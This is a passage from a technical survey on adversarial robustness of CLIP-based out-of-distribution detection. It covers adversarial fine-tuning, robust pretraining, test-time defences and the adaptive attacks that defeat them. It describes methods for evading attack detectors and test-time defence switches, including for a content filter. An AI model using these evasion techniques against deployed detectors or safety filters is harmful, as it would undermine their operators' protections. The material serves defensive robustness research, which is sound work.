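There is a good case for not requiring an OOD detector to catch adversarial attacks. A camera that counts wild animals is unlikely to be attacked, so a detector that rejects unfamiliar species is useful there even if an attacker could fool it. Detectors also tend to do well on either natural or attacked images but rarely both, according to Lorenz and colleagues, so requiring them to catch attacks could reduce accuracy on the images that most users have. And since an attacked image of a beagle is still in-distribution, an OOD detector that accepts it is correct, and the error is in the classifier.

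The security argument against stopping at the first level is that attackers choose their method after the defence is in place. Carlini and Wagner tested ten ways of detecting attacked images against attackers with no, partial and full knowledge of the detector, and defeated all ten. Two of the detectors had caught at least 98% of the attacks on handwritten digits made without knowledge of the detector. They then treated "attacked" as one more class and ran an ordinary label attack that had to end in a class other than "attacked". It succeeded every time with perturbations about 10% larger. On CIFAR-10 the increase was under 5%.

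Keeping the detector secret offers limited protection. An attacker with partial knowledge can train a similar detector on other data, attack it, and hope the attack also works on the real one. GeoDetect's adaptive test is a mild version of this. The attacker never saw the detector's reference images, but k-NN's detection performance still fell from 100% to 61.16%.

A first-level test is therefore useful mainly when a detector fails it, because a detector that misses attacks that ignore it will also miss attacks designed to evade it. Passing provides very little evidence that the detector can withstand a determined attacker. Requiring adaptive tests for every OOD detector would be excessive, but anyone who presents a detector as protection against attacks should have to run them, because a company might install it for that purpose.

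Rejecting every attacked image also gives attackers another way to get in-distribution images refused, which these detection scores don't measure. To make the pet app refuse a photograph of a beagle, an attacker no longer has to lower the photograph's MCM score and can instead add any perturbation crude enough to set off the attack detector.

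## Do robust encoders or test-time defences protect the score?

Encoders trained to resist attack probably give OOD scores some protection, but test-time defences probably do little against an attacker who knows about them. Both conclusions are partly inferred, because most of this research measures classification accuracy and nobody appears to have published a test of attacks on the OOD score of a CLIP model trained for robustness. The closest experiments use other encoders and find partial protection, which is weakest for near-OOD images.

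Accuracy under attack only partly measures how robust the score is. Suppose an attack lowers the beagle's similarity to "beagle" from 0.30 to 0.24 and leaves the other three breeds at 0.20. The label is still right, so the image passes an accuracy test. But its MCM score at τ = 1 is now 0.258, below the pet app's threshold of 0.26, so the app rejects it. Accuracy tests also leave out foreign images, which have no correct label, so they provide no direct evidence about OOD→ID attacks.

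### Training the encoder on attacked images

Fort tried two partial remedies, averaging two detectors and switching to the relative Mahalanobis distance, but neither changes the encoder. In adversarial fine-tuning, the developer attacks the current encoder at each training step and then adjusts its weights so that the same attack does less harm. The two best-known versions for CLIP, TeCoA and FARE, measure harm differently.

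TeCoA (2022) uses class labels. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, describe it as aligning each attacked image with the text for its correct class. With θ for the weights of the image encoder and p_y for the softmax probability of the correct class y, the objective is

min over θ of max over δ of [−log p_y(x + δ)],

where δ must stay within the budget. The inner maximisation is an ordinary label attack, and the outer minimisation trains the encoder to withstand it. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) credits TeCoA with recognising that standard adversarial training breaks the link between images and texts on which zero-shot classification depends. Keeping the class texts in the loss is meant to preserve that link.

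FARE (2024) uses neither labels nor texts. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, f₀, and trains the new encoder f to give an attacked image almost the embedding that f₀ gave the clean one:

min over θ of max over δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖².

FARE's inner attack closely resembles Away From Start, since it pushes the embedding as far as possible from its starting point, in any direction. FARE therefore also trains against the movements that an OOD→ID attack would use. TeCoA trains only against movements that cause misclassification, and only on images that have a correct class.

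Later methods change what the model is trained to match on attacked images. According to *AGFT* (2026), training on hard labels often disrupts CLIP's alignment of images and texts, so it trains the model to reproduce the original CLIP's probabilities for all classes on attacked images. This should suit MCM better than TeCoA's objective does, because MCM depends on how the highest similarity compares with the others. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) replaces the class labels with detailed captions. Lu and colleagues try to calibrate the model's uncertainty during fine-tuning, which is closer to what an OOD detector needs. All three methods are still designed for zero-shot classification.

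### How far the score can move if the embedding barely does

FARE's aim matters for OOD detection because a small change in the embedding can only cause a small change in the score. Let z be an image's original embedding and z′ its attacked one, both scaled to length one, and let d be the distance between them. For any text embedding t of length one,

|z′·t − z·t| = |(z′ − z)·t| ≤ ‖z′ − z‖ = d.

So no similarity can change by more than d, whatever the text is.

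The limit on how much the similarities can change also limits the scores. The log-odds of an MCM score equal the best class's similarity divided by τ, minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials for the other classes. Each term can change by at most d/τ, so the log-odds can change by at most 2d/τ. The same argument applies within each of NegLabel's groups, where the score compares the listed classes with the negative labels. The limit does not depend on the number of labels, so it stays the same even with 10,000 negative labels.

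In the pet app, the train's log-odds have to rise by 0.033 before the app accepts it. At τ = 1, this requires d to be at least 0.016, a rotation of just under one degree. Getting the beagle rejected requires d to be at least 0.024, or about 1.4 degrees. The rotation an attacker actually needs can be larger than these minimums. With class sentences as alike as in the earlier rotation example, it takes about 3.6 degrees to get the train accepted.

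FARE's loss also covers the case in which the attacker changes nothing (δ = 0), so it discourages the new encoder from moving the embeddings of clean images. If the loss is small for an image, its clean and attacked scores both stay close to the score the original CLIP gave the clean image. A developer could then gain robustness while keeping most of CLIP's OOD detection on clean images.

However, fine-tuning only lowers the average loss on the training images under the attack used in training. It guarantees nothing about an individual image, and out-of-distribution images may look very different from the training images. The accuracy results also show that attacks still move the embeddings a long way.

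### What fine-tuning costs

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, using a budget of 1/255 in both training and testing. The table gives classification accuracy.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Pets, clean | Pets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.69% | 1.15% | 87.44% | 1.04% |
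| TeCoA | 34.89% | 18.89% | 62.12% | 38.35% |
| FARE | 48.79% | 14.00% | 79.37% | 31.07% |

FARE preserves much more of the clean accuracy, but TeCoA resists the attack better. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack is 54% of clean accuracy for TeCoA and 29% for FARE. Changing pixel values by one intensity level therefore makes the FARE model misclassify most of the ImageNet photographs it would otherwise classify correctly.

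Those images would probably be open to ID→OOD attacks too, because an attacker who can change the label can often stop near the point where two classes tie, where the MCM score is low. If so, this kind of fine-tuning would make one-level attacks fail more often than they do now, but successful attacks would not be rare.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the model and the test images. In *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a ViT-L/14 version of TeCoA, trained on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 2/255, classified clean ImageNet images more accurately than the original CLIP (80.1% against 75.5%). But on ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in unusual places, its accuracy was only 47.6%, against 68.9% for the original. Xing and colleagues saw the same pattern and attribute it to overfitting. This is a bad sign for OOD detectors, which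 have to judge images that differ from those in the fine-tuning set.

Any loss in natural OOD detection is hard to predict from accuracy. The two were closely linked among Adaloglou and colleagues' CLIP models, which suggests that a 25-point fall in accuracy would substantially worsen detection. But Tu and colleagues found no clear link after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and adversarial fine-tuning is a special case of that.

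Ordinary classifiers give a more direct estimate. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) compared a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with an adversarially trained one, using CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution images. On clean images, adversarial training lowered the AUROC of MSP from 87.9% to 79.3% and that of the Mahalanobis distance from 88.5% to 81.4%. A robust CLIP could lose more or less, but a loss of several points seems likely. The developer would also have to set a new threshold, since the old one was chosen for the old encoder's scores.

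### Robust pretraining on web-scale data

Scale seems to help when robustness is part of the training objective. Wang and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model called ΔCLIP on attacked images throughout its pretraining, instead of repairing a finished model. They used DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion images with captions. The objective is CLIP's usual contrastive loss with an attacker inside it:

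min over θ of max over δ of L_con(x + δ, captions).

During training, the attacker alters a batch of images to match the wrong captions, and the image encoder learns to match the altered images with the correct ones. The text encoder, already trained on clean data, stayed frozen. To save computation, Wang and colleagues started with 112-by-112-pixel images and two-step attacks, and finished with 336-by-336-pixel images and four-step attacks. They estimated that adversarial training usually adds five to ten times the original computation.

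This objective resembles an OOD→ID attack more than TeCoA's does. A photograph of a train may share a batch with a caption about a beagle, and the encoder learns not to match the two even when an attacker has altered the photograph. TeCoA trains only on the class names of its fine-tuning dataset, while web captions cover nearly any class a user might list.

The next table gives zero-shot accuracy from the same study. The attacks had a budget of 4/255, and the number after TeCoA and FARE is the budget used in their training.

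| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | ObjectNet, clean | ObjectNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 76.6% | 0% | 71.7% | 0% |
| TeCoA ViT-L/14, 2/255 | 80.1% | 35.7% | 47.6% | 9.7% |
| FARE ViT-L/14, 2/255 | 74.5% | 17.4% | 53.4% | 4.7% |
| TeCoA ViT-L/14, 4/255 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 39.6% | 13.1% |
| FARE ViT-L/14, 4/255 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 43.9% | 9.7% |
| ΔCLIP ViT-H/14, 336 pixels | 74.8% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 42.9% |

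On ImageNet, ΔCLIP is 17.5 points more accurate under attack than the best fine-tuned model, and its clean accuracy is less than two points below that of OpenAI's model. The advantage is larger on ObjectNet, where ΔCLIP is more than three times as accurate under attack as any fine-tuned model. This is encouraging for OOD detection because the robustness extends to images very different from the usual training photographs.

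The comparison does not isolate the effect of scale. ΔCLIP has a larger encoder than the fine-tuned models, and it was trained on different images, with some synthetic captions and an additional captioning loss. Any of these differences could account for some of the gain. Still, adversarial training distinguishes ΔCLIP from both OpenAI's model, which scored 0% under the same attack, and the much larger ViT-G, which lost its OOD ranking in the earlier experiment.

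Wang and colleagues also found that robustness is hard to add downstream of the encoder. When they trained the chat model LLaVA on attacked images, the training collapsed with an ordinary CLIP encoder but made LLaVA even more robust with ΔCLIP.

ΔCLIP is not immune to attack. Under perturbations of 4/255, it misclassifies about a fifth of the ImageNet images it otherwise gets right. Detection is already weak on unperturbed images when the list of classes is long, so many out-of-distribution images start close to the threshold. A straightforward experiment would be to run MCM or NegLabel on ΔCLIP and attack the score.

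### OOD scores on other robust encoders

Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Killing it with Zero-Shot*, came closest to that experiment. They used ResNet-18, a small image network trained on ImageNet photographs to resist attacks. Their score sums an image's distances to its nearest neighbours among listed images, so the detector needs example images but no further training. The attack took 100 PGD steps on this score at 4/255, altering listed images to look foreign and foreign images to look listed.

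With each CIFAR-10 class in turn as the only listed class, the attack drove an ordinary ResNet-18 from an AUROC of 93.9% to 0.0%. The robust one fell from 89.7% to 62.4%, or to 60.6% under AutoAttack. So robust features made a large difference to a real OOD score, for about four points of clean AUROC. The protection was much weaker when the whole dataset formed the list:

| Listed images | Foreign images | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
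|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 84.3% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | FashionMNIST (clothing) | 97.3% | 85.8% |

When the encoder is robust, an out-of-distribution image's initial distance from the detection threshold seems to affect whether an attack succeeds. Ordinary encoders are so sensitive to pixel changes that tiny ones make even obviously foreign images pass as in-distribution, as happened with the SVHN digits in Fort's experiment. A robust encoder is less sensitive, so most handwritten digits, which start far from any CIFAR photograph, are still detected under attack. If the same holds for CLIP, larger models' better detection of unattacked images would also help under attack, but only after robust training.

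The robust encoder may still have helped where the table shows an AUROC below 50%, because the attacker could move both groups towards each other, which is a harsher test than Fort's. Mirzaei and Mathis used equally harsh conditions, with a budget of 8/255, for the CIFAR-10 classifiers described above. Under attack, adversarial training raised the AUROC of MSP from 0.0% to 16.0% and that of the Mahalanobis distance from 4.3% to 25.6%. These gains are far too small to make either detector useful at that budget.

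The nearest evidence for CLIP itself comes from a content filter. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) uses robust CLIP encoders, fine-tuned without labels, to detect not-safe-for-work images by comparing them with other images. Small perturbations completely degraded the filter when it used standard similarity measures. With the robust encoders, it stayed accurate under attack and performed about as well as before on clean images. This is promising for OOD detection, which also has to accept or reject each image, but the filter looks for one known kind of content, while an OOD detector has to reject anything outside its list of classes.

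### Detectors trained against attacks

Another approach trains the whole detector against attacks on its own decision. RODEO, which Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RODEO*, uses CLIP to produce foreign images for this training:

- A language tool looks for words close to the listed classes, such as "nail" for "screw", and RODEO adds phrases such as "broken screw".
- An image generator starts from a noisy photograph of a listed object, and CLIP steers it towards one of these words.
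- A filter discards any result that still looks too much like the listed class.
- A classifier then learns from attacked versions of the listed and generated images, with one extra class for everything foreign. Its output for that class is the OOD score.

The tests attacked both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images with 1,000 PGD steps at 8/255, and drew the out-of-distribution images from several datasets. RODEO's AUROC fell from 93.2% to 69.5% with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, and from 88.1% to 64.7% with CIFAR-100. PLP, the detector that Adaloglou and colleagues built on CLIP, started higher but fell from 98.4% to 0.1% with CIFAR-10 and from 93.7% to 0.0% with CIFAR-100. Under attack, using CLIP to make training images for a robust classifier therefore worked far better than relying on CLIP's own embeddings.

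Replacing the generated images with ordinary ImageNet photographs hardly changed the AUROC under attack for single CIFAR-10 classes (69.3% against 70.2%), but lowered it from 94.6% to 42.8% on MNIST. Generated images seem to help most when the listed images look unlike the photographs that a developer already has.

Mirzaei and Mathis's method, AROS, doesn't need foreign images. It first trains a classifier on attacked images of the listed classes and fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each class's embeddings. It then uses points from the unlikely outer parts of these distributions as fake foreign embeddings. Next, AROS adds a layer that treats each embedding as the starting state of a system that changes over time. The training loss favours stability, so that a slightly displaced embedding settles at the same resting point as the original. A final layer keeps the resting points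 for listed and foreign images apart.

Mirzaei and Mathis compared it with other detectors under 1,000-step attacks at 8/255 on both groups. Each cell gives the AUROC on clean inputs, then the AUROC under attack.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 listed, CIFAR-100 foreign | CIFAR-100 listed, CIFAR-10 foreign |
|---|---|---|
| CATEX, built on CLIP | 88.3%, 0.8% | 85.1%, 4.0% |
| ATD | 82.0%, 37.1% | 57.5%, 12.1% |
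| RODEO | 75.6%, 37.8% | 61.5%, 29.0% |
| AROS | 88.2%, 80.1% | 74.3%, 67.0% |

RODEO scores lower here than in its own paper because the average in that paper included out-of-distribution images that are easy to detect, such as handwritten digits. AROS leads by a very large margin, and it still scored 76.4% on the first task under Adaptive AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks.

One of the paper's control experiments suggests that its attack on the final score missed better perturbations. When Mirzaei and Mathis removed the encoder's adversarial training but kept the stabilising layers, AUROC on the first task was still 56.7% under attack. If the encoder is not robust, an attacker at 8/255 can probably give a foreign image nearly the same embedding as a listed one, and no layer above the encoder can distinguish identical embeddings. Perfectly swapping the two groups' embeddings would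 turn the clean AUROC of 90.1% into 9.9%, far below 56.7%. The full version of AROS has a robust encoder, so its 80.1% is more believable, but it should also be tested against an attack aimed directly at the embedding.

RODEO and AROS cannot directly replace zero-shot detection because they need images of the listed classes and must be retrained for each new list. A developer could train a robust CLIP once and use it with any list.

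### Counterattacks and false stability

Test-time defences process each image as it arrives, without changing CLIP's weights. Xing and colleagues based one such defence, test-time counterattacks (TTC), on an odd property of attacked images. When they added a little random noise, the embedding of an attacked image moved less than that of a clean image. They call this "false stability" and describe the image as trapped in the region of the embedding space where the attack has put it. With stronger noise, the embeddings of attacked images move more than those of clean images.

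TTC first adds random noise n to the image and measures

r = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

If r is at least 0.2, TTC treats the image as clean and goes no further. Otherwise it looks for the perturbation that moves the embedding furthest from where it is:

max over δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖.

By default, TTC takes two PGD steps with a budget of 4/255 and combines the perturbations from each step into a weighted sum. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, its accuracy was 38.41% on attacked ImageNet photographs, about twice TeCoA's, and 49.39% on clean ones.

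The counterattack has nearly the same objective as Away From Start, so if TTC mistakes a clean beagle for an attacked one, it may carry out an ID→OOD attack on the user's own photograph. If the image is a train disguised as a beagle, moving it away from its current embedding would probably lower the score, as the developer wants. If an attacker has already pushed a beagle away from every listed class, moving it further away may or may not restore the original content. Xing and colleagues designed the method for attacks that maximise the classification loss, so its effect in these cases remains an open question.

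TTC also weakens quickly under stronger label attacks. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* reports that TTC averages 27.2% accuracy over ten datasets with ViT-B/32 and 12.5% with ViT-B/16. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* that TTC collapsed under AutoAttack at that budget.

Their alternative, CSR, compares an image's embedding with that of a blurred copy. Moderate blurring barely changes the embedding of a clean or even a noisy image, but it shifts the embedding of an attacked image because attacks rely on fine detail that blurring removes. When the two embeddings differ substantially, CSR adjusts the image to bring its embedding closer to the blurred copy's and further from the original one. On average over 16 datasets, it beat the best earlier defence by 18.1 points under APGD, the main gradient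 attack in AutoAttack.

CSR's mechanism might carry over to OOD scores better than TTC's, because an attacked image of a train probably still looks like a train once it is blurred. An attacker could use coarse patterns instead of fine detail, but in tests by Nie and colleagues, such attacks needed a budget of about 16/255 to do the damage that fine-grained ones did at 2/255, and they left visible waves in the image.

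### Why attacked images can be easier to classify than clean ones

*Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* describes directional bias-guided defence (DBD), which classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16 and an attack budget of 4/255, its accuracy was 71.1% on clean images and 97.7% on attacked ones, so at least 26.6% of the images were misclassified when clean but classified correctly when attacked.

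DBD makes 31 altered copies of each image by cropping, compressing, blurring and adding noise, and keeps the 16 that CLIP classifies most confidently. If the image is clean, the copies' embeddings scatter around the original embedding. If it has been attacked, they all shift in about the same direction, because each alteration undoes part of the perturbation. DBD uses an average cosine to measure how well the shifts agree. If this average exceeds 0.8, DBD moves the original embedding by 2.5 times the average shift. Otherwise it uses the average of the copies' embeddings.

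The extra distance explains the strange result. A label attack uses the correct label y to push the embedding away from class y, a displacement of −c·u, where u points roughly towards the correct class. If the alterations undo 60% of this displacement, DBD moves the embedding 2.5 times as far, by 1.5c·u, which leaves it 0.5c·u closer to the correct class than it was before the attack. This corrects many photographs that CLIP originally got wrong, because the direction of the attack depends on the correct label. Over all datasets and settings, accuracy under attack was 34.8% when DBD moved the embedding only as far as the average shift, and 92.1% when it moved 2.5 times that distance.

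A control experiment supports this explanation. The researchers computed the attack from CLIP's own predictions instead of the correct labels, so the perturbation could not add any information about the correct labels beyond what those predictions already contained. Accuracy under attack then averaged 66.8% over six datasets, just below the clean 67.5%. (The paper gives the budget for this test as 4/255 in one place and 1/255 in another.) Recovering nearly all of the clean accuracy is still impressive, but the 97.7% measures how much label information the attack leaked and is weak evidence of CLIP's robustness.

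An OOD→ID attack doesn't reveal a correct class, because none of the listed breeds is correct for the train. The attack pushes the train's embedding towards "beagle", and reversing the push can at best restore the original embedding. Moving further has no benefit and might bring the embedding closer to another listed breed. An attack on the score of a listed image also reveals less than a label attack, since it pushes away from whichever class CLIP already ranks highest. In both cases, the 31 copies might still share a direction, because cropping and blurring weaken fine-grained perturbations of any kind, but the experiments cover only label attacks.

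DBD could also make natural OOD detection worse. It keeps the most confident copies of each image, which makes sense if every image belongs to a listed class. If the classes are pet breeds and the image is an ordinary photograph of a train, DBD keeps the crops and blurs that look most like some breed, and their average will tend to have a higher MCM score than the original photograph.

### When the attacker knows about the defence

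The main DBD results assume an attacker who knows CLIP but not the defence. The researchers also tested an attacker who knows both. Some of DBD's steps, such as image compression, have no useful gradient. When computing the gradient, this attacker treats those steps as if they did nothing and averages over several random runs of the other steps. On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 1.29% with ViT-B/16 at 4/255, and from 98.7% to 50.79% with a ResNet-50 at 1/255.

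For about 81% of the adaptive images, agreement among the copies still exceeded the threshold of 0.8. The researchers conclude that DBD could at least detect such attacks. But the attacker targeted only the label and had no reason to reduce the agreement. Other detectors of attacked images lose much of their accuracy once the attack also targets them, and the same could happen here.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests a score that measures whether a classifier's decision stays the same when the image changes slightly. The score normally ranks attacked images as less stable than clean ones. When the attack was also optimised for stability, the score's AUROC for detecting attacked images fell to 9% at 4/255 and 5% at 8/255, because attacked images looked more stable than clean ones. However, fewer of these attacks changed the label.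 A combined defence could exploit that trade-off, although a better adaptive attack might reduce it.

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) provides the broadest evidence, showing that six recent test-time defences for CLIP fail under basic adaptive attacks and that their published robustness was substantially overestimated. Each defence relies on a measurement that should differ between clean and attacked images to decide whether to change CLIP's prediction. The paper's attack, CLIP-MAD, exploits this shared weakness by manipulating the measurement, without needing the defence's full gradient. It markedly reduced robustness across 13 datasets.

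TTC, DBD and CSR each have a switch of this kind. TTC's depends on movement under noise, DBD's on agreement among copies, and CSR's on similarity to a blurred copy. An attacker who wants a train accepted would have to keep the switch in the "clean" position while raising the OOD score. That is harder than raising the score alone, and some attacks would fail. But if the switch stays off, TTC and CSR compute the score with an ordinary CLIP encoder, which can be fooled by changing pixel values by one level.
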